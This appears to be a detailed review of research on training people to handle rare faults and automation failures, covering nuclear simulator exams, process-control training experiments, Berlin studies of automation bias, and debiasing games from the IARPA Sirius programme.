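The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactor operators, changed its rules in 1987 so that candidates take part of their operating test on a simulator, normally a full-scope one that reproduces the whole control room of a particular plant. Licensed operators must also requalify through a programme that lasts no more than two years and includes an annual operating test. Other industries are less strict. According to *Training the Field Operator for High Consequence Processes*, a trade article from Industrial Automation India, some refineries use no simulators.

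A requalification exercise might begin with the simulated plant running at full power. A supervisor reads out the procedures and gives the orders. One operator works the reactor controls, another looks after the turbine and the water supply to the steam generators, and a technical adviser checks whether the crew's explanation still fits the readings. After ten minutes the instructors make one pressure sensor fail, to see whether the crew compares it with the others. Ten minutes later they jam a relief valve open. The pressure falls, the reactor shuts down automatically and the emergency pumps start. The crew has to recognise that water is escaping, close a second valve in the same pipe and leave the pumps running until the reactor clearly has enough water.

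The examiners decide beforehand which actions are critical. Here, those would be closing the second valve and leaving the pumps on. A crew that misses one can now fail even with a good average score. The examiners also rate how the crew diagnosed the fault, followed procedures and communicated. In a debrief, the crew reviews what it believed at each stage, and the instructors compare this with the simulator's record. Operators who fail must retrain and pass before they return to duty.

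A full simulator can reproduce difficulties that a written exercise cannot. Kluge (2014), in *Controlling Complex Technical Systems*, reports that a severe failure in a nuclear plant can change the status of 500 alarm indicators in the first minute and more than 800 within two. The effects of an operator's action may also take minutes to appear, so she can easily mistake a slow response for a failed one.

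Passing a simulator drill does not prove that the crew understood the fault. After Three Mile Island, nuclear plants rewrote their emergency procedures so that crews could respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure, before they knew the cause. This is sensible, but it means a crew can do the right thing without a correct diagnosis. Crews in a drill also know that something is about to fail. Airline pilots expect failures in routine training too, and they responded less well when familiar emergencies came unexpectedly.

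### Drill, understanding and learning from errors

Plants have had little research to guide their choice of training method. In *Designing training for process control simulators*, Kluge, Sauer and colleagues (2009) combined a field study of current practice with a review of laboratory and field research. They found that simulator training varied considerably between organisations and often had little theory or evidence behind it. They were looking for methods that would help trainees keep a skill through a long period without use (temporal transfer) and apply it to problems they had never met (adaptive transfer).

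The main training methods differ in how trainees learn to handle faults. In drill and practice, they repeat the steps for each fault until the sequence takes little effort. Knowledge-based training teaches them how the parts of the plant affect one another, so they can reason about a fault that has no procedure. In error training, they work with little guidance, and the instructor tells them to expect mistakes and learn from them.

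Members of the same research group compared several methods on a simulated spacecraft life-support system, a type of simulation also used in research on automation bias. Automatic controllers keep the cabin's oxygen, carbon dioxide, pressure, temperature and humidity within limits. When something breaks, the trainee has to identify the fault, order the right repair and keep the cabin stable in the meantime, so suspicion alone is not enough. However, the system offers no diagnosis for her to accept or reject, so the experiments measure how well people find faults, not how well they judge a machine's advice.

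Kluge, Ritzmann and colleagues (2011), in *The interaction of drill and practice and error training with individual differences*, trained 38 electronics apprentices for about five hours on five faults. One group drilled each fault five times with detailed instructions. The other practised each fault three times in the same total time, with guiding questions and posters that encouraged mistakes. Nine weeks later, the drilled apprentices correctly diagnosed about 65 per cent of the practised faults and the others about 27 per cent (figures implied by the paper's regression results). On new faults, the type of training made no significant difference, and the apprentices overall diagnosed only a third correctly.

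The gap on practised faults is large, but the two groups came from training centres in different cities, so some of it may not be due to the training. The apprentices also hadn't volunteered; their supervisors had signed them up. Any lack of interest probably hinders self-directed learning more than it hinders drills.

The result also conflicts with research on simpler tasks. In a meta-analysis by Keith and Frese (2008), error training had a moderate benefit overall, 0.44 of a standard deviation, and a larger one on new problems. Many of those studies taught people to use software, where a wrong command usually has an obvious result. In the spacecraft simulation, the trainee gets no signal that she has made a mistake, and its effects can mix with those of the fault. People cannot learn from errors they don't know about. Reviewers of AI output often never find out which of their decisions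 were wrong, so a drill for them would have to include that feedback.

Burkolter, Kluge and colleagues (2010), in *Comparative study of three training methods for enhancing process control performance*, randomly assigned technical students to three kinds of training, and 40 completed all the tests. The first group drilled each fault five times. The second practised each fault three times and concentrated alternately on diagnosing it and on keeping the cabin stable, to learn to divide their attention. The third did the same, but the instructor also froze the simulation and asked what the readings were, what they meant and what to do next. The table shows the percentage of faults each group diagnosed wrongly.

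| Training | Faults | Straight after training | After 2 weeks | After 6 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drill | Practised | 21.5 | 51.3 | 33.3 |
| Drill | New | 46.2 | 51.3 | 46.2 |
| Shifting attention | Practised | 40.0 | 59.0 | 41.0 |
| Shifting attention | New | 38.5 | 51.3 | 38.5 |
| Shifting attention, with questions | Practised | 50.0 | 57.1 | 52.4 |
| Shifting attention, with questions | New | 53.6 | 52.4 | 35.7 |

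Drill again gave the best results on practised faults. On new faults it had no advantage, and after six weeks the students who had answered questions did better by a few answers, with 15 wrong diagnoses out of 42 compared with 18 out of 39 for the drill group. The overall pattern, in which the best method depends on whether the fault is familiar, was statistically significant for speed of diagnosis but only at a lenient 10 per cent level for accuracy. It is also unclear why the questions would have helped, because the students who answered them were no better than the others at describing the state of the system in the later tests.

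### General rules for unfamiliar faults

A few general rules are much quicker to teach than a full understanding of the plant. In *The effects of heuristic rule training on operator performance*, Sauer, Burkolter and colleagues (2008) taught six such rules to 19 trainee operators from Swiss chemical companies. One rule was not to confuse one fault with another. The rules took 25 minutes of a four-hour course, while a control group of 20 spent that time learning how the European space programme recruits astronauts. Both groups took a test a week later.

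The trainees with the rules diagnosed 37.0 per cent of faults wrongly, compared with 53.3 per cent in the control group. Their error rate was lower on both practised faults (29.6 against 48.3 per cent) and new ones (44.4 against 58.3 per cent). But on the hardest faults, which nobody could repair, their cabin readings were out of range 21.6 per cent of the time, compared with 16.3 per cent in the control group. They also reported more fatigue (54 against 37 on a scale of 100).

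This improvement cannot all be credited to training, because the rules stayed in view throughout the test on a card beside each screen, on three posters and on a slide projected across about six square metres of wall. A plant could put up the posters without running the course. Scoring a drill on diagnosis alone is also risky, because the trainees in this experiment who found more faults were worse at keeping the system safe while they looked for them.

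Teaching operators how the system works may prepare them better for new faults. Sauer and colleagues cite an experiment by Hockey, Sauer and Wastell (2007) in which operators taught this way handled new faults better on several measures and understood the system better. The general rules had not improved understanding. But in-depth teaching demands more of trainees, and Sauer and colleagues proposed the rules partly as an alternative for trainees who were not ready for it.

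A plant that can list its most dangerous faults should therefore drill them. It should not expect those drills to prepare operators for other faults, and, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out, instructors cannot stage a fault that nobody has foreseen. Burkolter and colleagues suggest starting with drill and adding broader exercises once operators know the basic procedures. That fits the case of the private pilots who struggled to diagnose autopilot failures while they were still learning the autopilot. These comparisons also did not test drills that mix faults from the start. The students practised each fault four times by itself before they met it mixed with others, whereas the airline pilots who coped best with a new emergency had practised failures in an unpredictable order.

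### How quickly fault-finding fades

Skill decay, the loss of a skill through lack of use, is a particular problem with rare faults.

In the experiment by Burkolter and colleagues, the drill group misdiagnosed 22 per cent of practised faults (14 of 65) straight after training and 51 per cent (20 of 39) two weeks later, even though they could consult the manual during the test. After another four weeks, their error rate was down to 33 per cent, although nobody had taught them anything in between.

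The students diagnosed faults better at six weeks than at two weeks, although people do not normally regain a skill by going longer without practice. Burkolter and colleagues suggest that the students concentrated on keeping the cabin stable at two weeks and on diagnosis at six, when they had forgotten more and relied on the manual. Their control of the cabin did get worse over those four weeks. Alternatively, the two-week test may have acted as a refresher, because it gave everybody 45 minutes of practice. The tests also used different sets of faults, and the last set may have been easier. Two earlier experiments with the same simulation also found that diagnosis improved from the first test to the second while control got worse, which fits either of the first two explanations.

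If the two-week test did act as a refresher, 45 minutes of practice without any teaching restored about three-fifths of what the drill group had lost, which would be a large gain for so little practice. We can't tell whether it did, because the experiment had no comparison group that went straight from training to the six-week test.

The loss may level off after the first few weeks. After nine weeks, the drilled apprentices in the experiment by Kluge and colleagues got about 65 per cent of practised faults right, close to the drilled students' 67 per cent after six weeks. The comparison is rough because the people and some of the faults were different, and the apprentices repeated a short introduction to the system before the test.

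None of these trainees had more than a few hours' initial practice. Experienced operators presumably forget more slowly, but the experiments cannot show by how much, so they don't provide a timetable for refresher training. They do suggest that a newly trained operator should return to the simulator within weeks, and that a first refresher after a year would probably come far too late.

### Evidence from real plants

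Severe plant failures are so rare that researchers can seldom compare how a crew did in the simulator with how it did in a real emergency. So nobody knows how well a good simulator score predicts good decisions in a real one.

The indirect evidence is weak. *How a Plant Simulator can Improve Industrial Safety*, an engineering paper, cites studies in which operator training was associated with fewer accidents and abnormal situations. But companies that spend more on training probably also spend more on maintenance and equipment, and either could explain the difference. Comparing nuclear plants with refineries that have no simulators would be even less informative, because the industries differ in almost everything that affects safety. Three Mile Island is good evidence that poor training can contribute to a disaster, but we can't estimate from it how many disasters good training has prevented.

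Sauer and colleagues describe a study by Sonntag and Schaper (1988) in which apprentices in complex automated production plants learnt general rules for finding faults. They worked more systematically and made fewer diagnostic errors than a control group. This workplace evidence carries more weight than a test on an imaginary spacecraft, though the participants were apprentices and the faults were not emergencies.

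Plant owners could learn more from smaller disturbances. Reactors sometimes shut down unexpectedly without serious danger, and the control room keeps a record of what the crew did. A company with several plants could compare these records with the same crews' responses to similar events in the simulator. But most of these shutdowns are of a kind crews have practised many times, so the company would learn little about how they would handle a fault they had never seen.

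## Does experience of automation failures in training make people check more carefully?

People who have experienced an automated aid's failures check it more carefully, but mainly for the kind of failure they have met. The most direct evidence comes from the Berlin Institute of Technology, where psychologists compared students who had seen a diagnostic aid fail with students who had only been warned that it might. Students who had experienced missed alarms watched more closely for them, but accepted a wrong diagnosis as readily as the other students. The experiments were small, and in Berlin the test came no more than a few hours after the training.

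### A simulator that records checking

The Berlin experiments used AutoCAMS, a spacecraft life-support simulation similar to the one on which the apprentices and technical students had practised fault-finding, but with an automated aid. When a valve leaks or a sensor breaks, the aid raises an alarm and displays a diagnosis and the steps for dealing with the fault. The student can accept the diagnosis or work out the fault herself. If she orders the wrong repair, the fault remains and she has to keep the cabin stable by hand. She must also write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears, which leaves her less time to check the aid.

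To check the aid's diagnosis, the student has to click on a tank, a flow meter or a graph to see its reading, which appears for ten seconds. The computer logs every click. The researchers worked out in advance which readings, usually two to four, would confirm or refute each diagnosis, so they could score how completely each student had checked before accepting it. This score measures complacency directly, whether or not the aid was right.

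A click shows that the reading was on the screen but not that the student took it in, and this difference turned out to matter. Checking also takes more work in AutoCAMS than in a control room where the gauges are always visible, so the amount of checking in AutoCAMS is a poor guide to the amount in a real plant. The comparisons between groups are more informative. In each Berlin experiment, the students who had not seen the aid fail were still told that it could and that they should cross-check it, so any difference between the groups comes from experiencing failures rather than from being told about them.

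### Missed alarms and wrong diagnoses

An aid like this can miss a fault, or it can raise an alarm but name the wrong fault. Students can catch missed faults by checking the readings when there is no alarm, and wrong diagnoses by checking them after an alarm. Researchers who study warning systems call trusting that no alarm means no fault "reliance" and acting on an alarm "compliance". They disagree about whether the two are independent.

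The Berlin group first tested the effect of exposing trainees to wrong diagnoses in an experiment with 24 participants. Trainees who had met wrong diagnoses in training later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been warned. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report that 21 per cent of the participants still followed a wrong diagnosis in the test. The exposed trainees looked at the readings no more often than the others while the aid was silent.

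That last result came from an exploratory analysis, so the group ran a second experiment, this time with missed alarms. For *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who had not followed the instructions. The students spent a four-hour session learning to find faults by hand. On another day they practised with the aid for an hour, during which ten faults occurred. The aid detected all ten for one group and missed two for the other. To make sure that group noticed the misses, the researchers had them record every fault and gave them feedback every 20 minutes on how well they were detecting faults.

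The 100-minute test followed in the same session. The aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth and last.

| | Warned only | Warned, and met missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault appeared | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first missed alarm | 80% | 18.2% |
| Failed to notice the second missed alarm | 22.2% | 18.2% |
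| Relevant readings opened before accepting a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The percentages are consistent with eight of 10 warned students and two of 11 exposed students overlooking the fault at the first missed alarm. The warned group should have had 12 members, so two are apparently missing from the count. Even if both had noticed the fault, eight of 12 would have overlooked it, still far more than two of 11. With so few people, exposure could plausibly have reduced the share who overlooked the fault by anywhere from about 19 to 81 percentage points.

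The gap between the two groups had almost closed by the second missed alarm. By then the warned students had experienced a real failure, which seems to have helped them as much as two staged failures had helped the others. This is known as the first-failure effect, in which people cope worst with the first failure after the automation has worked for a long time. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, also studies the first failure and distinguishes missing advice from wrong advice.

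Exposure to failures in training therefore helped students only with the first failure they faced afterwards. That help can be very valuable when failures are rare and dangerous. If the aid in a chemical plant fails once in five years, nearly every operator will face a first failure with no experience of one on the job, and a mistake could destroy the plant. If the aid failed every week, operators would learn the same lesson at work within a month, and the training would add little.

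### Why the lesson stayed so narrow

Missed alarms in training made no measurable difference to how the students treated diagnoses. Over the first nine faults, when only one group had seen the aid fail, both groups opened about 60 per cent of the relevant readings. With 11 students in one group and 12 in the other, though, a moderate difference could have gone undetected. The errors on the last fault are weaker evidence, because by then both groups had seen the aid miss two alarms during the test itself.

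Seventeen of the 23 students followed a wrong diagnosis even though the aid had missed an alarm one fault earlier. Evidently, people can see an aid fail without coming to doubt everything it produces.

This makes sense because the drill on missed alarms contained eight correct diagnoses and no wrong ones. From that evidence, a student could reasonably conclude that the aid sometimes misses a fault but correctly names the faults it finds. Bahner and colleagues think it is desirable for people to judge each function separately, since they can then trust each part of a system as far as it deserves. But the drill left out a failure that later occurred, so they conclude that training should include failures of every automated function.

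However, Bahner and colleagues acknowledge that Muir and Moray (1996) found distrust spreading from one function of a system to another. Users therefore do not always keep their trust in different functions separate, and whether they do may depend on how distinct the functions look to them. An alarm and a diagnosis are easy to tell apart, but users may find it harder to separate the functions of a system that produces everything as similar-looking text.

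A later experiment tested what 45 participants retained a week after training. They trained for three and a half hours on a simulated industrial process, each with an aid that was always right, sometimes gave wrong diagnoses, or sometimes missed faults. The test a week later lasted three hours and included both kinds of failure for everyone. Those who had trained on missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis, and wrong diagnoses generally led to many more errors than missed faults did.

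This agrees with the Berlin results. If training on missed alarms also teaches people that the diagnoses are sound, it might make them more likely to accept wrong diagnoses than no training at all. The experiment had only about 15 people per group, too few to settle that. But a company that stages only missed alarms, perhaps because they are easiest to program, may not have prepared its staff for bad advice.

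Training also left the three groups with different levels of trust in the aid at the start of the test, but those differences disappeared after three hours of new experience with it. If a course works mainly by lowering trust, its effect will probably fade soon on the job, where staff see how the real system performs.

### One early failure, followed by good performance

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey describe two opposing feedback loops in *Misuse of automation*. In the first, correct diagnoses from the aid raise the user's trust, so she checks less. Since the aid is usually right, checking less does her no harm, and she checks even less. In the second, a failure lowers her trust and she checks more. They tested how these loops interact in the largest experiment of the group, with 88 engineering students.

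The students spent the first day learning to find faults by hand and had to pass a test on the second. On the third day they were warned to cross-check every diagnosis, then worked with the aid. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. It then gave five correct diagnoses over half an hour, or 20 over two hours, and finally a wrong one. The other students had the same sessions without the early failure. Because the early failure came while students were working with the aid, the experiment is closer to planting a known error in live work than to a training course.

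The table shows how many students followed the final wrong diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses beforehand | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

One earlier failure cut the errors by more than three-quarters, but this estimate is uncertain because it rests on 11 errors. In an exact statistical test on the totals, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 5 per cent of the time. The true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 30 percentage points.

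Nearly all of the benefit also came from the short session. The comparison was six errors against none after five correct diagnoses, but three against two after 20. This difference could be due to chance. Even so, the error counts give no good reason to believe that a single failure still protects people after 20 correct diagnoses, let alone after the thousands that a reliable system would make between failures.

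The results for checking are more encouraging. Throughout the two-hour sessions, students who had met the early failure opened 97.4 per cent of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0 per cent for the others. They therefore skipped about a third as many, and the gap did not narrow significantly. Their trust in the aid dropped sharply after the failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. A questionnaire about trust would have suggested that the lesson was wearing off while the students were still checking almost everything. Anyone evaluating a drill should therefore record what people do as well as asking how much they trust the system.

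It is less clear whether these students judged better or had merely become more suspicious. Reichenbach and colleagues do not report how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so nobody can calculate their sensitivity or response criterion. Two findings indirectly suggest that they judged better. The students with the early failure opened more of the relevant readings, which gave them better evidence for their decisions. They also did not take significantly longer over each diagnosis, so the extra checking apparently added little time.

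Manzey and colleagues analyse the same 88 students in their 2012 paper. It therefore adds detail to this result but does not replicate it.

### Looking at the evidence without taking it in

Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had skipped some of the necessary readings and five had opened them all, including every one that contradicted the diagnosis.

As soon as each student decided, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what she had seen. Four of these five students could not report it correctly. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, although the meter had shown a much lower value. The fifth remembered the contradictory readings but could not give a clear reason for following the aid anyway. Of the 77 students who caught the wrong diagnosis, all but four recalled everything they had checked.

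Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". The student still does the checks she learnt but no longer thinks about the results, which makes this a different problem from complacency in the usual sense. Some of the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* likewise produced evidence of a defect and then misread it.

An earlier experiment by the same group, the first of two in the 2012 paper, suggests that such errors are common when people have never seen the aid fail. Forty-two students worked with one of three versions of the aid, and 14 worked without one. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Eighteen of the 42 students followed it, and 11 of those 18 had opened every reading needed to check it. Thirteen of the 14 students without an aid identified the fault, so it was not especially hard to find.

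While the aid was right, students who later caught its error spent about as long on each reading as students who missed it. When the aid was wrong, those who caught the error slowed down, presumably because they had noticed that something did not fit, while the others kept to their usual pace.

This limits what a checklist can achieve. Training people to open the right gauges will improve their checking score, but the students in this experiment already opened more than 90 per cent of the necessary readings, and 43 per cent of them still accepted the wrong diagnosis. A drill would have to make trainees say what each reading means for the diagnosis before they accept it. The process-control instructors who froze the simulation to ask such questions got mixed results, so the idea is reasonable but unproven.

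The students also checked less completely when checking was harder. When two readings were enough to verify a diagnosis, they opened 97.6 per cent of the necessary readings. For the most complex faults, where they also had to intervene in the system and watch the effect, they completed 91.1 per cent of the steps. The students whose aid also carried out the repairs skipped the most steps on those faults. Training that includes only failures people can detect from two readings therefore practises checks they already do well.

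### Explaining the bias and telling people to verify

Failure exposure takes a simulator and several hours. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who introduced the concept of automation bias, looked at remedies that need little time or equipment. In a second experiment with the simplified flight console, Skitka gave 144 students one of three sets of instructions. One group heard that they could check the aid's recommendations against the gauges and the map, and the other two heard that they must. The experimenter also told one of these two groups that people tend to rely too much on such aids, described omission and commission errors, and explained how to avoid both.

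Forty-eight of the students worked alone and the other 96 worked in pairs, for a total of 96 crews. For half the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with each recommendation. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong recommendations.

Crews given the ordinary instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong recommendations. Those told they had to verify followed 3.31, and those also told about the bias followed 2.59. Skitka reports the last figure as significantly lower than both of the others. But with about 32 crews in each group, the scores vary too much to support more than the comparison with the ordinary instructions. The difference between 3.31 and 2.59 could easily be chance, so the results don't establish whether explaining the bias added anything to the order to verify.

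None of the instructions reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. The students' task probably explains why. A recommendation on the screen prompted them to check it, but nothing prompted them to look for an event that the aid failed to announce. To catch one, they had to keep watching the gauges while also steering with a joystick, and a sentence of advice is unlikely to sustain that effort for long. In Berlin, a warning also failed to keep people checking, but experiencing two missed alarms succeeded, at least for the length of the test.

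The "Verify" prompt had no effect on errors of either kind. It appeared with every recommendation, right or wrong, so it didn't help the students decide which ones to doubt, and they probably soon stopped reading it. Adding a second crew member made no difference either. According to Skitka, a parallel study with pilots at NASA's Ames Research Center also found that automation bias persisted in two-person crews, so the students' inexperience cannot fully explain the problem.

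Neither the Berlin experiments nor Skitka's can show whether combining an explanation of the bias with experience of failures works better than either alone. All the students in the Berlin experiments received a warning, and none of the groups in Skitka's went through a course of staged failures.

### Can training prevent automation bias?

The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. This would conflict with the results from Berlin if it meant that training has no effect. But Dietrich Manzey, who co-wrote the review, is very unlikely to have thought that experience of failures was useless. He had already worked on the first experiments with failure exposure, and two years after the review he and his colleagues wrote that designers of training should consider giving operators practical experience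 of automation failures.

Experiencing failures in training did not prevent every later error. Two of the 11 students who had trained on missed alarms still overlooked the first one in the test, and two of the 44 who had met a wrong diagnosis followed another later that day. Hospitals have some reason to use failure exposure to reduce errors, but they cannot rely on it alone if they need to catch every serious one.

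The evidence suggests that experiencing failures in training has a partial effect, largely confined to the type of failure practised. People exposed to failures made fewer errors of the same type, though the difference was large in a small experiment and borderline in a bigger one, and they checked more in both. The evidence that exposure doesn't protect against other types is weaker, because it comes mostly from small experiments that found no difference. However, the result was the same whether the Berlin students had practised on missed alarms or on wrong diagnoses, and in the experiment with the week's delay, people who had trained on one type also made errors of the other.

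The review gives a reason why the effect should be partial. It treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping problems of attention that arise from the person, the situation and the system together, and training can change only the person. An operator who has learnt to doubt the aid still has other tasks, and if there are enough of them she will look away from the gauges anyway. The benefit of exposure should therefore shrink as the workload rises, but the Berlin experiments did not test this because they kept the side tasks the same throughout.

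Nearly all of these participants were students, and most of the evidence comes from one research group and one simulator. Engineering students are a fair substitute for trainee operators, and the Berlin students had at least learnt to find the faults by hand before they used the aid, but they are a poor substitute for people who have used the same system for ten years. Manzey and colleagues point out that over-reliance usually develops over months or years, while laboratory experiments have to produce it within hours. Experienced operators might be much more complacent than any student in the experiments, and two staged failures might make little impression on them. They also have far more at stake than students paid €70 to take part.

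The staged failures were also far more frequent than real ones. In the drill on missed alarms, the aid missed one fault in five, and a student who expects that rate has good reason to keep watching. Nobody has shown that the same drill would keep an operator alert to a failure that occurs once in 1,000 cases.

Nobody seems to have directly replicated the Berlin experiments in 2020 or later. Trials have since tested whether training helps doctors catch a language model's errors, but both the aid and the training differed from those in the Berlin experiments. A useful replication would train working operators on missed alarms, wrong diagnoses or both, and test them on both types of failure several months later. It would also have to count how often they rejected correct diagnoses.

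## Do games about biased thinking change real decisions?

Some of the Berlin students opened every reading that contradicted the aid's diagnosis and still accepted the diagnosis. More practice with the same machine may not fix this, because the problem is how people treat evidence against what they already believe. US intelligence agencies worried that their analysts had a similar problem and paid for computer games to correct it. People who play these games do better on tests of biased thinking and keep most of the gain two or three months later. The evidence that the games change real decisions is much weaker. It comes mainly from one classroom exercise, in which the right answer was also the cautious one.

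### The Sirius programme

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) quotes a 2005 report to the US president on the search for weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Analysts were so sure that Iraq had the weapons that they discounted contrary evidence. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief and to interpret new evidence in its favour.

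The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, launched the Sirius programme in October 2011 to find out whether serious games could reduce confirmation bias and five other biases. According to IARPA's *SIRIUS Overview*, the programme was to run for 50 months in two phases, each covering three biases. Several teams independently built games and tested them in rounds, and only the best games advanced. One contractor, Raytheon BBN, won $10.5 million, according to news carried by ATD, an association for workplace trainers.

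Only two teams completed the whole programme. The defence contractor Leidos led one of them, which included the games company Creative Technologies and psychologists from Boston University and Carnegie Mellon University.

### How one game works

Symborski, Barton and colleagues (2017), in *The Design and Development of Serious Games Using Iterative Evaluation*, describe the two games that the Leidos team built. In the first, *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, the player searches New York for a neighbour who has disappeared. The story has three episodes, and each follows the same steps:

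1. The player explores and makes decisions on limited evidence. Eight decisions over the whole game invite confirmation bias.
2. Experts on the screen define the biases, give examples from professional life and suggest remedies.
3. The player learns how biased her own decisions were and how she could have avoided the bias.
4. She solves practice problems and gets immediate feedback, then moves on to the next episode.

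The designers put the decisions before the lesson because players who don't yet know what the game is about are more likely to show the bias. The explanation is then about a mistake they have just made.

In one type of problem, someone has baked a cake with margarine, honey and brown flour in place of the usual ingredients, and it has turned out well. The player has to test whether the honey was the reason. The better test is to bake another cake with the margarine and brown flour but replace the honey with sugar. If the cake is just as good, the honey was not responsible. Baking another cake with honey is tempting but less useful, because a second success would leave the margarine and the flour as possible causes. The general lesson is to choose a test that could prove the favoured explanation wrong.

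The first version of the game reduced confirmation bias by only 2.2 per cent, although players had received explanations and feedback. The team then added four more situations that invite the bias, and practice problems with feedback. In the final version, the bias fell by 28.5 per cent straight after play and was still 15.6 per cent lower eight weeks later. The team made several changes at once, so we can't tell how much the practice contributed. But the first version's poor result shows why developers need to measure a game's effect even when its design follows good theory.

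### The game against a video

Morewedge and colleagues compared each game with an instructional video about the same three biases, assigning people at random. In the first experiment, 160 people played one game and 83 watched a video. In the second, 156 played the other game and 82 watched a different video. Everyone answered questions that measured the biases before the training, straight afterwards, and again online after eight weeks (first experiment) or 12 weeks (second). The questions were different each time but similarly difficult.

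The table shows how far the average bias score fell from its level before training, beside the targets that IARPA had set.

| | Game | Video | IARPA's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, straight after | 46% | 19% | 50% |
| First experiment, after 8 weeks | 35% | 20% | 35% |
| Second experiment, straight after | 32% | 26% | 75% |
| Second experiment, after 12 weeks | 24% | 19% | 65% |

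The first game did clearly better than its video at both tests and came close to the targets. The second game's advantage after 12 weeks was small enough to be due to chance, and it fell far short of its targets. (Symborski and colleagues report reductions of 41 and 29 per cent for its final version, which is still well below them.)

The games lasted about an hour and the videos half an hour, so the extra time might explain some of the difference. However, half the players in the first experiment stopped after one episode, and their overall bias did not differ significantly from that of players who finished. Neither experiment included an untrained group, so some of the reduction in bias may come from answering similar questions a second time, although that would affect players and viewers alike.

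The videos were better at teaching people to recognise and name the biases. In the first experiment, viewers' scores rose from 35 to 69 out of 100, and players' from 36 to 59. Yet the players' own answers were less biased than the viewers', so an employer who compared the courses by quizzing staff about biases would have picked the less effective one.

### Which biases improved

The averages combine biases that have very different relevance to oversight. Symborski and colleagues report these reductions for the final version of each game:

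| Bias | What it means | Straight after | After 8 or 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | Favouring evidence for what one already believes | 28.5% | 15.6% |
| Fundamental attribution error | Explaining behaviour by character and neglecting circumstances | 58.9% | 40.8% |
| Bias blind spot | Thinking oneself less biased than other people | 57.7% | 61.1% |
| Anchoring | Giving one piece of information too much weight | 17.8% | 16.0% |
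| Representativeness | Judging probability by what looks typical | 61.7% | 46.3% |
| Projection | Assuming that others share one's feelings and views | 43.0% | 25.4% |

The two biases that fell least, confirmation bias and anchoring, matter most to someone who checks a machine's output, because she often sees the machine's answer before forming her own. The headline figures therefore probably overstate what an overseer would gain, although percentages from different questionnaires are only roughly comparable.

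Blind spot scores improved most in the long run, but this may be weak evidence of better judgement. To answer the questions, people compare their own bias with that of others. After an hour of learning about their mistakes, players could easily rate themselves as more biased without weighing evidence any better.

### An unannounced business case

Earlier training against bias had often failed to carry over to unfamiliar problems unless it was extensive, as in a statistics course, or people knew they were being tested. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) therefore tested the effect of the first game when nothing reminded people of it.

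HEC Paris, a business school, offered its graduate students a free session of the game to improve their managerial decisions. Of 318 students, 316 volunteered, and they chose from sessions spread over 20 days. When one of their ordinary courses had them solve a business case that was not on the syllabus, only some had played the game.

In the case, the student runs a motor-racing team and must decide whether to race or withdraw. Withdrawing has a large, certain cost, while racing pays well unless the engine fails. One graph shows the temperatures at which engines failed in earlier races, with no clear pattern. A second shows the temperatures of the races without a failure. Only a student who compares the two can see that the engine is almost certain to fail in the cold weather on the day of the race. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

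Sellier and colleagues excluded 26 students who might have known the case already, leaving 290. Of the 108 untrained students, 72.2 per cent chose to race, compared with 58.8 per cent of the 182 who had played the game. The difference is 13.4 percentage points, though the true figure could plausibly be from about 2 to 24. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* originally described trained students as 29 per cent less likely to make the worse choice, but the publisher's abstract now gives 19 per cent, which matches these figures.

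The researchers count this as transfer outside the laboratory because the students did not know the case was connected to the game. Different staff ran the game and the case, the subject changed from corporate fraud to motor racing, and the students made a single decision instead of answering multiple-choice questions.

It is less clear how long the benefit lasted. Of the students who had played up to 11 days before the case, 56.8 per cent chose to race, compared with 63.2 per cent of those who had played at least 43 days before and 72.2 per cent of untrained students. Sellier and colleagues found no significant difference between the two trained groups, and so no sign that the effect had faded. But only 57 students had played at least 43 days before, and the difference between them and the untrained students could also easily be due to chance.

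### Better judgement or more caution?

The students chose their own sessions, so the keener ones may have played earlier. Sellier and colleagues answer this objection fairly well. The benefit remained when they adjusted for students' grades and scores on a short reasoning test. It also appeared among the 50 students who played within a day before or after the case, who are unlikely to have differed much in keenness because they booked sessions so close together. In that group, 50.0 per cent of the trained students chose to race, compared with 85.7 per cent of the untrained.

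A harder problem is that withdrawing was both the right choice and the cautious one, so a student whom the game had made more cautious in general would have done better without understanding the graphs. The experiment had no case in which racing was right, so we don't know how often trained students would have withdrawn from a race they should have entered. Similarly, a drill that contains only wrong AI outputs can't measure how often trainees would reject correct ones.

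Sellier and colleagues measured students' confidence in their decisions to try to rule out caution as the explanation for the training's effect. Trained students were less confident, but this did not account for the effect. However, confidence is a poor measure of caution, because a person can be confident that the cautious choice is right.

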